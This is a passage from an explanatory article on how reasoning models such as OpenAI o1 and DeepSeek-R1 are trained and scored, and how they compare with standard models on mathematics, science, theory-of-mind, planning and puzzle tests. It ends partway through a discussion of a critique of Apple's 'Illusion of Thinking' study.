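# Comparing reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 with standard models on hard text and visual tests

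## What reasoning models are and how they are scored

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. A standard model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, answers directly or after a short explanation. Researchers have since compared the two on mathematics contests, graduate-level science questions and picture puzzles. They want to know how much the extra reasoning helps, and whether it helps as much when the problem contains an image.

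The line between reasoning models and standard models is somewhat blurry. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as "foundational" models, which handle simple or single-step tasks, and separates them from o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which include a thinking process. But standard models can also work step by step, and users have prompted them to do so since at least 2022. Reasoning models differ in their training and, as a result, in how much they write.

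### Tokens and chains of thought

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher settings it takes less likely ones more often. The same model can therefore get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

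Generating each token takes roughly one pass through the network, so a model that must answer at once can do only a fixed amount of calculation. Intermediate steps allow more calculation, because whatever the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A chain of thought is a series of such steps, written in ordinary language before the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got existing models to write out chains of thought by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. One test question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample solution in the prompt gave only the final answer, but reached the correct answer of 9 when the sample showed its working, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Worked examples more than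 doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On single-step problems, they improved accuracy very little or lowered it.

Two of their control experiments help explain why writing out steps works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, which gave it extra tokens but no reasoning. In the other, it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did better than answering directly. For those models, at least, the benefit came from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer, not from extra computation alone.

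### Training a model to write long chains

Prompting draws out chains of reasoning that a model can already write, while reinforcement learning, or training by reward, changes which chains it tends to write. A developer first trains the model on a huge volume of human text, a stage called pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes a second stage, in which the model receives feedback on its solutions to difficult problems. OpenAI has published few details of that stage for o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its own model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

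DeepSeek's researchers began with a model that had only been through pre-training. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program checked the final answers. In mathematics the program compared the answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. A right answer earned a reward, and so did putting the working between designated tags. Nothing in the reward depended on whether the working itself was sound. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

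$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and we count only the accuracy reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets $A_i \approx 1.73$ and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from them. The method therefore needs questions that the model can sometimes solve and whose answers a program can check. Mathematics and programming have many such questions.

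Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students. Its responses grew much longer although no reward depended on length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek's researchers present this as the model's own development, which is mostly fair, but their choices also contributed. At about step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. They also acknowledge that the pre-training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of these habits from those answers.

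DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of example answers. Imitation alone can also produce a reasoning model, and *s1* built one from only 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning.

### Thinking tokens, effort and test-time compute

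Thinking tokens are the tokens a reasoning model writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, its models usually write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per response. OpenAI hides these tokens from the user but charges for them as output. In DeepSeek's tests on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on average, while GPT-4o's whole output averaged 711 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

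Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, while train-time compute is the computation used to train it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, plots the model's accuracy on AIME against each kind of compute, and accuracy rises in both plots. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so equal steps along them multiply the compute by the same factor. If a model's accuracy rises at a steady rate on such a plot, each further percentage point requires more additional compute than the last.

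Developers let users control part of this through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI now has seven levels, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though few of its models support all of them. The setting only influences the amount of thinking, since at any given level a model still writes less on easy tasks. Researchers can use cruder methods on open models. *s1* shortened the thinking by cutting it off, and lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" when the model would have stopped.

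An evaluator can also cap the number of tokens, and it is easy to set the cap too low. A model that reaches the cap while still thinking returns no visible answer, and if the grader marks the blank as an error, the score partly reflects the cap. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A reasoning model's score is hard to interpret without the effort setting and the cap. For o1's launch results, OpenAI mostly used the maximum test-time compute setting.

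### How a model takes in an image

In its system card for o1, a safety report from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reports that the first o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, could not natively accept images, but the full o1 could. The full o1 is therefore a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and answers in text.

In the most common published design, the software cuts the image into small square patches, and a separate network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. A further step converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form the language model uses for words and sit next to the question's tokens in the input. An image 336 pixels square, cut into patches 14 pixels square, gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. To write each new token, the language model uses all the earlier tokens, both image and text, and gives some more weight than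 others.

Problems can arise before the model generates its first thinking token. If the software shrinks a chart from 2,000 pixels wide to 336, a label 12 pixels high shrinks to 2 pixels, too small to read. Newer systems accept larger images and use more tokens to represent them, which helps with small print. The encoder's training can also cause problems. Many encoders learned by matching pictures with their captions, which seldom include details such as which of two crossing lines is on top or how many squares a shape covers. Many encoders also process the picture without reference to the question, so they cannot favor the details needed to answer it.

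A perception error is a wrong answer caused by misreading an image rather than by faulty reasoning. For example, if the image tokens make a 3 on one side of a right triangle look like an 8, the model can apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly and still get the wrong length. More reasoning may expose a contradiction, and some systems let the model crop or enlarge the image and look again. Without such a tool, a longer chain of reasoning uses the same image tokens as a short one.

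### Scoring repeated attempts

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single pass through a test gives a noisy score. Evaluators therefore often ask each question several times, and they can combine the results into a score in different ways.

The most common score is pass@1, the average share of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. If a model answers a question correctly in three of four attempts, its pass@1 on that question is 75%, and its score for the whole test is the average over all questions. *DeepSeek-R1* used 64 attempts per AIME question at a temperature of 0.6. It avoided a temperature of zero because that made long outputs repeat themselves and scores vary widely between versions of the model.

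The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. With n attempts at a question, of which c are right,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no right answer. If three of four attempts are right, every pair includes a right answer, so pass@2 is 100%. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.75)^2$ gives 94%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. If one of four attempts is right, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 50% and pass@4 is 100%.

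Pass@k can make a weak model look strong. The Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt each, and a version with further training solved 77.5% when the researchers could pick one that passed the tests from 100 attempts. That is useful to a programmer who has tests to run, but much less useful to someone who has a hundred conflicting answers and no way to check them. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts are right.

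Majority vote, also called consensus or self-consistency, needs no checker. The evaluator collects the final answers and scores only the most frequent one. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that many lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. In the example with three right attempts out of four, the question gets full credit under majority vote and 75% under pass@1. If only one of the four is right, the vote fails if two of the wrong attempts agree.

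A score based on a vote among 64 attempts is called cons@64. OpenAI published both pass@1 and cons@64 scores for o1. Voting raised its AIME result from 74% to 83% but slightly lowered its result on a set of biology questions. A chart that shows one model's consensus score beside another's pass@1 does not compare the models on the same measure.

### From o1-preview to the models of late 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 in December. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). This let outside researchers read the model's complete chains of thought, whereas OpenAI had chosen to hide o1's. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini followed in April 2025. OpenAI still sold two separate model families at that point, and its *Reasoning best practices* contrasts reasoning models such as o3 with GPT models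 such as GPT-4.1.

Other developers were already combining reasoning and standard models into one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, let users switch thinking on or off. OpenAI's later GPT models offer similar control through the effort setting, which in GPT-5.5, for example, accepts "none".

o1 itself is now history. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement in April 2026 and set its shutdown for October 23, 2026. By mid-November OpenAI no longer had o1 on its list of upcoming shutdowns. o3 is due to go on December 11, 2026 and the last versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. The original comparisons between o1 and GPT-4o can no longer be rerun through OpenAI's standard service, so later readers depend on what researchers recorded at the time.

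The leading models of late 2026 all reason before they answer, and users cannot turn the reasoning off in some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, rejects any request that sets the effort to "none", so an evaluator can compare its low and high settings but cannot test it without reasoning.

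## Choosing the two models to compare

To measure how much reasoning helps, an evaluator needs one score with reasoning and one without, from models that are otherwise as alike as possible. Such pairs are hard to find because developers usually change more than the reasoning in a single release. Evaluators have used five kinds of pair, and each kind measures something different.

### Two products

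The earliest comparisons set one product against another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and o1. Customers can use such a comparison to see how much better the new product is, but it is much less useful for finding the cause, because the products may also differ in training data, size, release date and tools.

OpenAI does not disclose which base model it used for each reasoning model, so even the shared base is a guess. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains how outsiders try to infer this. Two models whose pre-training text ends at different dates probably have different bases, and similar prices suggest similar sizes. Epoch AI calls GPT-4o the "likely predecessor" of o1 and thinks o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead.

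A product name can also refer to more than one model. The o3 OpenAI previewed in December 2024 and the o3 it released in April 2025 were different models with substantially different scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each request. Anyone who tests GPT-5 through the router gets a mixture of the two models, and the mixture can change from month to month because OpenAI keeps retraining the router.

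### Sibling checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Some developers pre-train one model and then make two checkpoints from it, one that answers directly and one that thinks first. Alibaba's Qwen team did this with Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the two versions share their architecture, size and about 2.2 trillion tokens of pre-training on text and images. The team then fine-tuned the Instruct version on ordinary answers and the Thinking version on long chains of thought.

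A gap between the two models can therefore come from their fine-tuning data, but not from size or pre-training. For the Thinking version, the team favored problems that baseline models often got wrong and removed visual mathematics problems that a text-only model could solve without the picture. This meant the Thinking version was trained on harder problems as well as longer answers.

The Instruct version was also trained on reasoning data. The pre-training shared by both models included more than 12 million picture problems with long solutions written by a strong reasoning model. If both models learned something from those solutions, the gap between them understates how much reasoning data contributed in total.

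### One model with thinking on and off

Using a model that can turn thinking on and off controls for more than comparing two separate models, since both scores come from the same weights. With Qwen3, the user adds "/no_think" to the prompt, and the answer then starts after an empty thinking block. The difference in score shows what the thinking tokens contribute in that model.

Comparing a model with its thinking on and off does not show what reasoning training contributed, because the model has the weights this training produced in both modes. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the team first trained the larger models to imitate long chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and only then taught them to answer directly as well.

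Turning thinking off in a hybrid model often removes only part of the reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on, using an average of 11,394 tokens per answer. With thinking off, it scored 24% and still used 4,062 tokens, several times what GPT-4o used in DeepSeek's tests on contest problems. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared hybrid models with an ordinary instruction-tuned model and described their no-thinking mode as a softened form of thinking.

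Further training can make the two kinds of model even harder to distinguish. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined models trained with reinforcement learning while thinking was switched off. Much of their improvement came from thinking that leaked into the answers, so a higher score did not necessarily mean that the model had learned a new way to solve problems. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which answers with thinking off ended up nearly as long as those with it on.

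Leaked reasoning raises the "off" score and makes the gain from thinking look smaller. But if a developer concentrates on the thinking mode, the model with thinking off may do worse than a dedicated standard model built on the same base, which makes the gain look larger. Combining the modes can also slightly lower the thinking mode's scores. Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% on the 2024 AIME before the team added direct answering, and 81.4% at the end of training.

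Evaluators can also change more than the thinking setting between runs. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Qwen's flagship model scored 35.3% with thinking off and 70.7% with it on. But the evaluators instructed the model to return only the program when thinking was off, and removed that instruction when it was on. Some of the 35-point gap may come from not letting the model show its working in the "off" runs.

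A model's thinking can be turned off in two ways, and the choice can affect its score. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested open models that take images, 13 of which had an official thinking mode. The researchers tried the official "off" setting, and also left thinking on but supplied an empty thought. The models wrote no thinking tokens either way, but several scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video with the empty thought.

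### One model at several effort levels

When users can't turn thinking off, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, an evaluator can compare effort levels or token limits while the weights, training data and release date stay the same. This comparison measures how much accuracy improves with more thinking, but it doesn't include a standard model.

The measured gain from reasoning depends heavily on which thinking settings the evaluator compares. *Sanzaru* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Flash through the same 216 games at three settings. In each game, a team of AI players had to agree on how to deal with a bomb. The teams succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. Comparing only the limited setting with thinking off would have shown a gain of 10 points instead of 39.

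The limit also changed how the teams failed. The number of games that ran out of time fell from 75 to 41, but the number that ended in a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. A little thinking led more teams to act but did not make their actions more accurate.

Unlike a low effort setting, a hard limit can stop the model in the middle of an argument. Qwen3's software then inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now because the user has limited time. *S1Arena-MM* cut the thought off after a set number of tokens without ever telling the model its budget. A poor score at a small budget may result more from the interruption than from the amount of thinking.

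### Before and after reinforcement learning

To find out what reinforcement learning adds, researchers compare a model before and after it. DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are close to an ideal pair because they have the same architecture, size and pre-training.

The weakness of this comparison is that it starts from a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions. The base model's score therefore depends a lot on the prompt, and part of the later gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required format. The base model is also not new to reasoning, since *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its pre-training data contained many examples of worked reasoning in mathematics and code.

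The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the base model and gained 62 points on the 2024 AIME. Qwen3-235B-A22B gained 15 points in its first round of reinforcement learning, from 70.1% to 85.1%, but it had already learned to imitate long chains of thought. We therefore can't conclude from these gains that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked four times as well as Qwen's.

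Some reasoning models had no reinforcement learning of their own and were distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of another model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes DeepSeek-R1 from the R1-Distill family, which are existing standard models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The Qwen-based ones were trained on about 800,000 samples. In the Qwen team's tables, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model of the same family and size, scores 18.8%. That gap came from training on the outputs of R1, a model about 20 times as large, and not from reinforcement learning on the smaller model.

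### Why the standard baseline moves

Developers also distill reasoning models into standard ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek did this a month before it released R1. An internal version of R1 generated accurate solutions to mathematics, programming and logic problems, but they were too long and poorly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained specialist models to combine R1's checking and reflection with a more concise style, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on their best answers.

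The method raised an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model's average answer roughly doubled in length, from 769 to 1,510 tokens, but it remained a standard model.

DeepSeek-V3 is an awkward baseline for R1 because an earlier version of R1 helped to train it. R1 also started from DeepSeek-V3's base model and reused some of its fine-tuning data. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, about 41 points above DeepSeek-V3 (39.2%) and 70 above GPT-4o (9.3%). Epoch AI cites the links between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one reason it is hard to say how much R1's reasoning training contributed.

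Standard models have also improved under unchanged names. In Qwen's published results for the 2025 AIME, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 7.6% and a March 2025 version scored 26.7%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 28.8% to 46.6% with its March 2025 update. A paper that reports a gain "over GPT-4o" without naming the version leaves about 19 points of uncertainty on this test.

### A worked example with Qwen3

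Qwen3-235B-A22B shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Alibaba released it in April 2025 with a switch that turned thinking on or off. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reported that Alibaba dropped the switch in July and said it would train separate models to get the best quality. It then released Instruct-2507, which only answers directly, and Thinking-2507, which always thinks first. Both have the same size and number of layers as the April model.

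The scores below come from Qwen's model cards (the technical summaries published with the weights) for Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Standard score from | Reasoning score from | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April model, thinking off | April model, thinking on | 24.7 → 81.5 (+56.8) | 62.9 → 71.1 (+8.2) |
| Instruct-2507 | Thinking-2507 | 70.3 → 92.3 (+22.0) | 77.5 → 81.1 (+3.6) |
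| April model, thinking off | Thinking-2507 | 24.7 → 92.3 (+67.6) | 62.9 → 81.1 (+18.2) |
| Instruct-2507 | April model, thinking on | 70.3 → 81.5 (+11.2) | 77.5 → 71.1 (−6.4) |

The "gain from reasoning" on AIME ranges from 11 to 68 points, depending on which two models are compared. On GPQA it can be negative, because July's standard model beats April's reasoning model. The last two rows are poor comparisons because they mix the effect of reasoning with three months of other improvements, but a comparison between two products can easily have the same flaw without anyone noticing.

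The comparisons in the first two rows are both defensible, but their gains on AIME differ by 35 points. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since Instruct-2507 had only 29.7 points left to gain, while the April model with thinking off had 75.3. As a share of the wrong answers removed, the AIME gains are almost the same, at 75% for the April pair and 74% for the July pair. On GPQA the shares are 22% and 16%. The smaller point gain on AIME is therefore not enough to conclude that thinking had become less useful for mathematics.

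It is also unclear how "standard" Instruct-2507 is. It writes no separate thinking block, but Qwen recommends asking it to reason step by step on mathematics problems and allowing it 16,384 tokens of output, so it can do a lot of reasoning in the visible answer. Its 46-point lead over the April model with thinking off may come from better training in direct answering, longer visible working, distillation from a reasoning model, or some mix of these, and we can't tell which from the model card. The thinking scores are also hard to compare, because Qwen allowed Thinking-2507 up to 81,920 tokens on reasoning tasks but limited the April model to 38,912 on AIME.

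### Which pair suits which question

The evaluator should pick a pair that differs in what the question asks about and in as little else as possible. If the standard model is a separate model, it should date from about the same time as the reasoning model, and the evaluator should report the exact versions and average answer length for both.

| Question | Pair to use |
|---|---|
| Should a customer switch to the new product? | The two products, with the settings and tools the customer would use |
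| Which of a developer's two models suits a given task? | Sibling checkpoints from the same release |
| Is it worth turning thinking on in this model? | The same model with thinking on and off |
| How much thinking is worth paying for? | The same model at three or more effort levels |
| What did reinforcement learning add? | The checkpoints just before and just after it |

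## What o1 gained on text, and where reasoning helps less

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published the model's scores beside those of GPT-4o. Comparing two products can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the scores show that o1's gains over GPT-4o were much larger on some tests than on others.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and o1

The table below has pass@1 scores that OpenAI published for four text tests and two tests with images. The last column is the share of GPT-4o's errors that o1 removed:

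$$\frac{\text{o1} - \text{GPT-4o}}{100 - \text{GPT-4o}}$$

On AIME, for example, GPT-4o had 90.7 points left to gain and o1 gained 65.1 of them, or 72%.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest problems with whole-number answers | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 50.6 | 77.3 | 54% |
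| MATH | High school competition problems | 60.3 | 94.8 | 87% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects | 88.0 | 90.8 | 23% |
| MMMU | College-level questions with diagrams, charts and other images | 69.1 | 78.2 | 29% |
| MathVista | Mathematical questions about figures, charts and photographs | 63.8 | 73.9 | 28% |

In the text of its announcement, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12% (1.8 of 15 questions), not 9.3%, and does not explain the difference. Using 12% lowers the share of errors removed only from 72% to 71%.

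These scores are for o1 at maximum test-time compute, and customers could not yet use that model. The o1-preview model released that day scored 44.6% on AIME, with 39% fewer errors than GPT-4o.

o1 removed more than half of the errors on the mathematics and science tests, but less than a third on the two tests with images. One possible explanation is that many of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMMU and MathVista were perception errors, which longer reasoning does little to correct.

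The table is weak evidence for that, because the tests differ in much more than their images. MMLU has no images, and o1 removed an even smaller share of the errors there. Within GPQA Diamond, o1 removed 82% of the errors in physics, 41% in chemistry and 20% in biology, based on OpenAI's scores by subject. A low share may simply mean that a test depends more on knowing facts than on working something out, which could also be true of MMMU.

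Faulty questions can also distort the comparison. Suppose the answer key were wrong for 5% of MMLU's questions. A model that answered all the others correctly would score 95%, and o1 would have removed 40% of the avoidable errors instead of 23%. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score also greatly change the share of errors removed. o1-preview scored 92.3%, slightly better than the full o1, and so removed 36% of the errors.

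The largest gains came in subjects where answers follow from a chain of exact steps and where a program can most easily check them during training. OpenAI found a similar pattern when it showed human raters unlabeled answers to open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reported only modest scores for o1 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

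### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. It requires inference, but the steps are harder to check than those of a calculation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions about theory of mind.

In HiToM's stories, people leave a room one by one while others move an object between containers. The easiest question is where the object really is. Harder ones are about where one person thinks it is, or where one person thinks another thinks it is, up to four levels deep. ToMATO's questions are about the speakers in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wider range of beliefs, emotions and intentions.

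The nine models form five pairs, with GPT-4o used twice. Each cell shows the standard model's accuracy and then the reasoning model's.

| Pair | HiToM (%) | ToMATO (%) | ToMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
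| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The standard model did better in 8 of the 15 comparisons, including all five on ToMATO, but it did not do better in any on ToMBench. The biggest difference was on HiToM's hardest questions, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.6%. On the easiest ones, both scored about 98%.

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning lowers accuracy on such questions. Most of R1's wrong answers on HiToM were very long, with lengths peaking at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with thinking off.

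But a limit on output length may explain much of this. Wherever they could adjust the setting, the researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens, less than a tenth of what OpenAI recommends reserving. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,200 characters, the length at which the peak in R1's wrong answers begins. If the limit applied to R1, many of those answers may be wrong because the model ran out of tokens before it could answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B did better when forced to answer earlier. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which can make R1's long outputs repeat themselves.

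Gong and colleagues also blame the multiple-choice format. In the failed attempts they read, the models often looked for reasons to support one of the options instead of following the story. Removing the options raised R1's HiToM score from 54.9% to 69.1% but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B with thinking off from 55.7% to 51.0%. This result is better evidence of a real weakness, though shorter chains of thought without the options could have produced part of R1's improvement.

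The differences on ToMATO are small, between 0.5 and 5.7 points, and the study's baseline scores vary by about as much between experiments. DeepSeek-V3 scores 69.4% on HiToM in the main comparison but 66.5% as the baseline in another experiment, and Qwen3-32B with thinking off scores 58.6% and 52.5%. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that reasoning training helps as much on social questions as in mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence that reasoning makes models worse at social questions.

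Thinking also changed which questions a model got right. On HiToM's hardest questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with it off. The totals, 107 with thinking and 97 without, don't show these differences, though some of them are probably due to chance.

### Planning

Planning problems should suit reasoning models better than questions about people's beliefs, because they have exact rules and a program can check every answer. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview and o1-mini within a week or so of their release, using PlanBench, a benchmark the group had developed in 2022.

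Most of the test used Blocksworld, in which the model must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another by moving one block at a time. The 600 problems had 3 to 5 blocks and needed 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of them, and the best standard model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. o1-preview solved 97.8%, but the smaller o1-mini solved only 56.6%.

The researchers then disguised the same problems by replacing the words for actions and relationships with unrelated ones. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the logical structure. GPT-4o solved none of the disguised problems, and no standard model reached 5%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back, GPT-4 solved 10%. o1-preview solved 52.8% of the disguised problems. The researchers also tried replacing the words with random strings, in case the first disguise had appeared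 in o1-preview's training data, and it solved 37.3% of that version.

o1-preview's accuracy fell a lot, but it still led GPT-4o by 53 points on the first disguise, compared with 62 on the original problems. Familiar words helped o1-preview, but they can't explain most of its lead. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues found a similar drop in Logistics, a set of package-delivery problems, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

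On longer problems, o1-preview did even worse. It solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Its number of thinking tokens also stopped rising as the problems got longer. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited the preview's thinking, which may have lowered its score.

o1-preview was also poor at recognizing that a problem had no solution. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it said so in 27 cases, returned an empty plan in 19 and wrote a full but necessarily wrong plan in 54. With the random-string disguise it made the opposite mistake too, and called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

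Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost $42.12, about 65 times as much as GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in well under a second each. Anyone who can write the problem in the formal language such programs use would get more reliable plans from them than from o1-preview, faster and at lower cost.

Results have changed with later models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks. They gave three conventional planners 30 minutes per problem and gave the language models no tools.

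| System | Ordinary problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1, a standard model | 20 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are separate products, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them. Still, GPT-4.1 failed on nearly everything, as earlier standard models had. Of the problems it had solved undisguised, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 6% when they were disguised, compared with 41% for R1.

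Gemini often recognized which well-known domain lay behind the random strings, but this does not seem to be why its score held up. Its reasoning traces showed that it recognized four of the eight domains, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. Its total fell by seven problems in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and also by seven in the other four, from 141 to 134.

The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners are still well ahead when the task is to find the shortest one.

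### Puzzles of growing size

Researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that keep the same rules but get steadily bigger. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), became the best-known argument that these models have a basic limit.

One of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a line. The fourth puzzle is Blocks World.

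The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size with up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, although the reasoning models reached that point at larger sizes.

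Two further results suggested that the problem was more than a lack of computation. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, even though they had most of their token allowance left. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size.

#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

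In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. The most damaging point was that Apple's researchers had tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and counted every answer as a failure.

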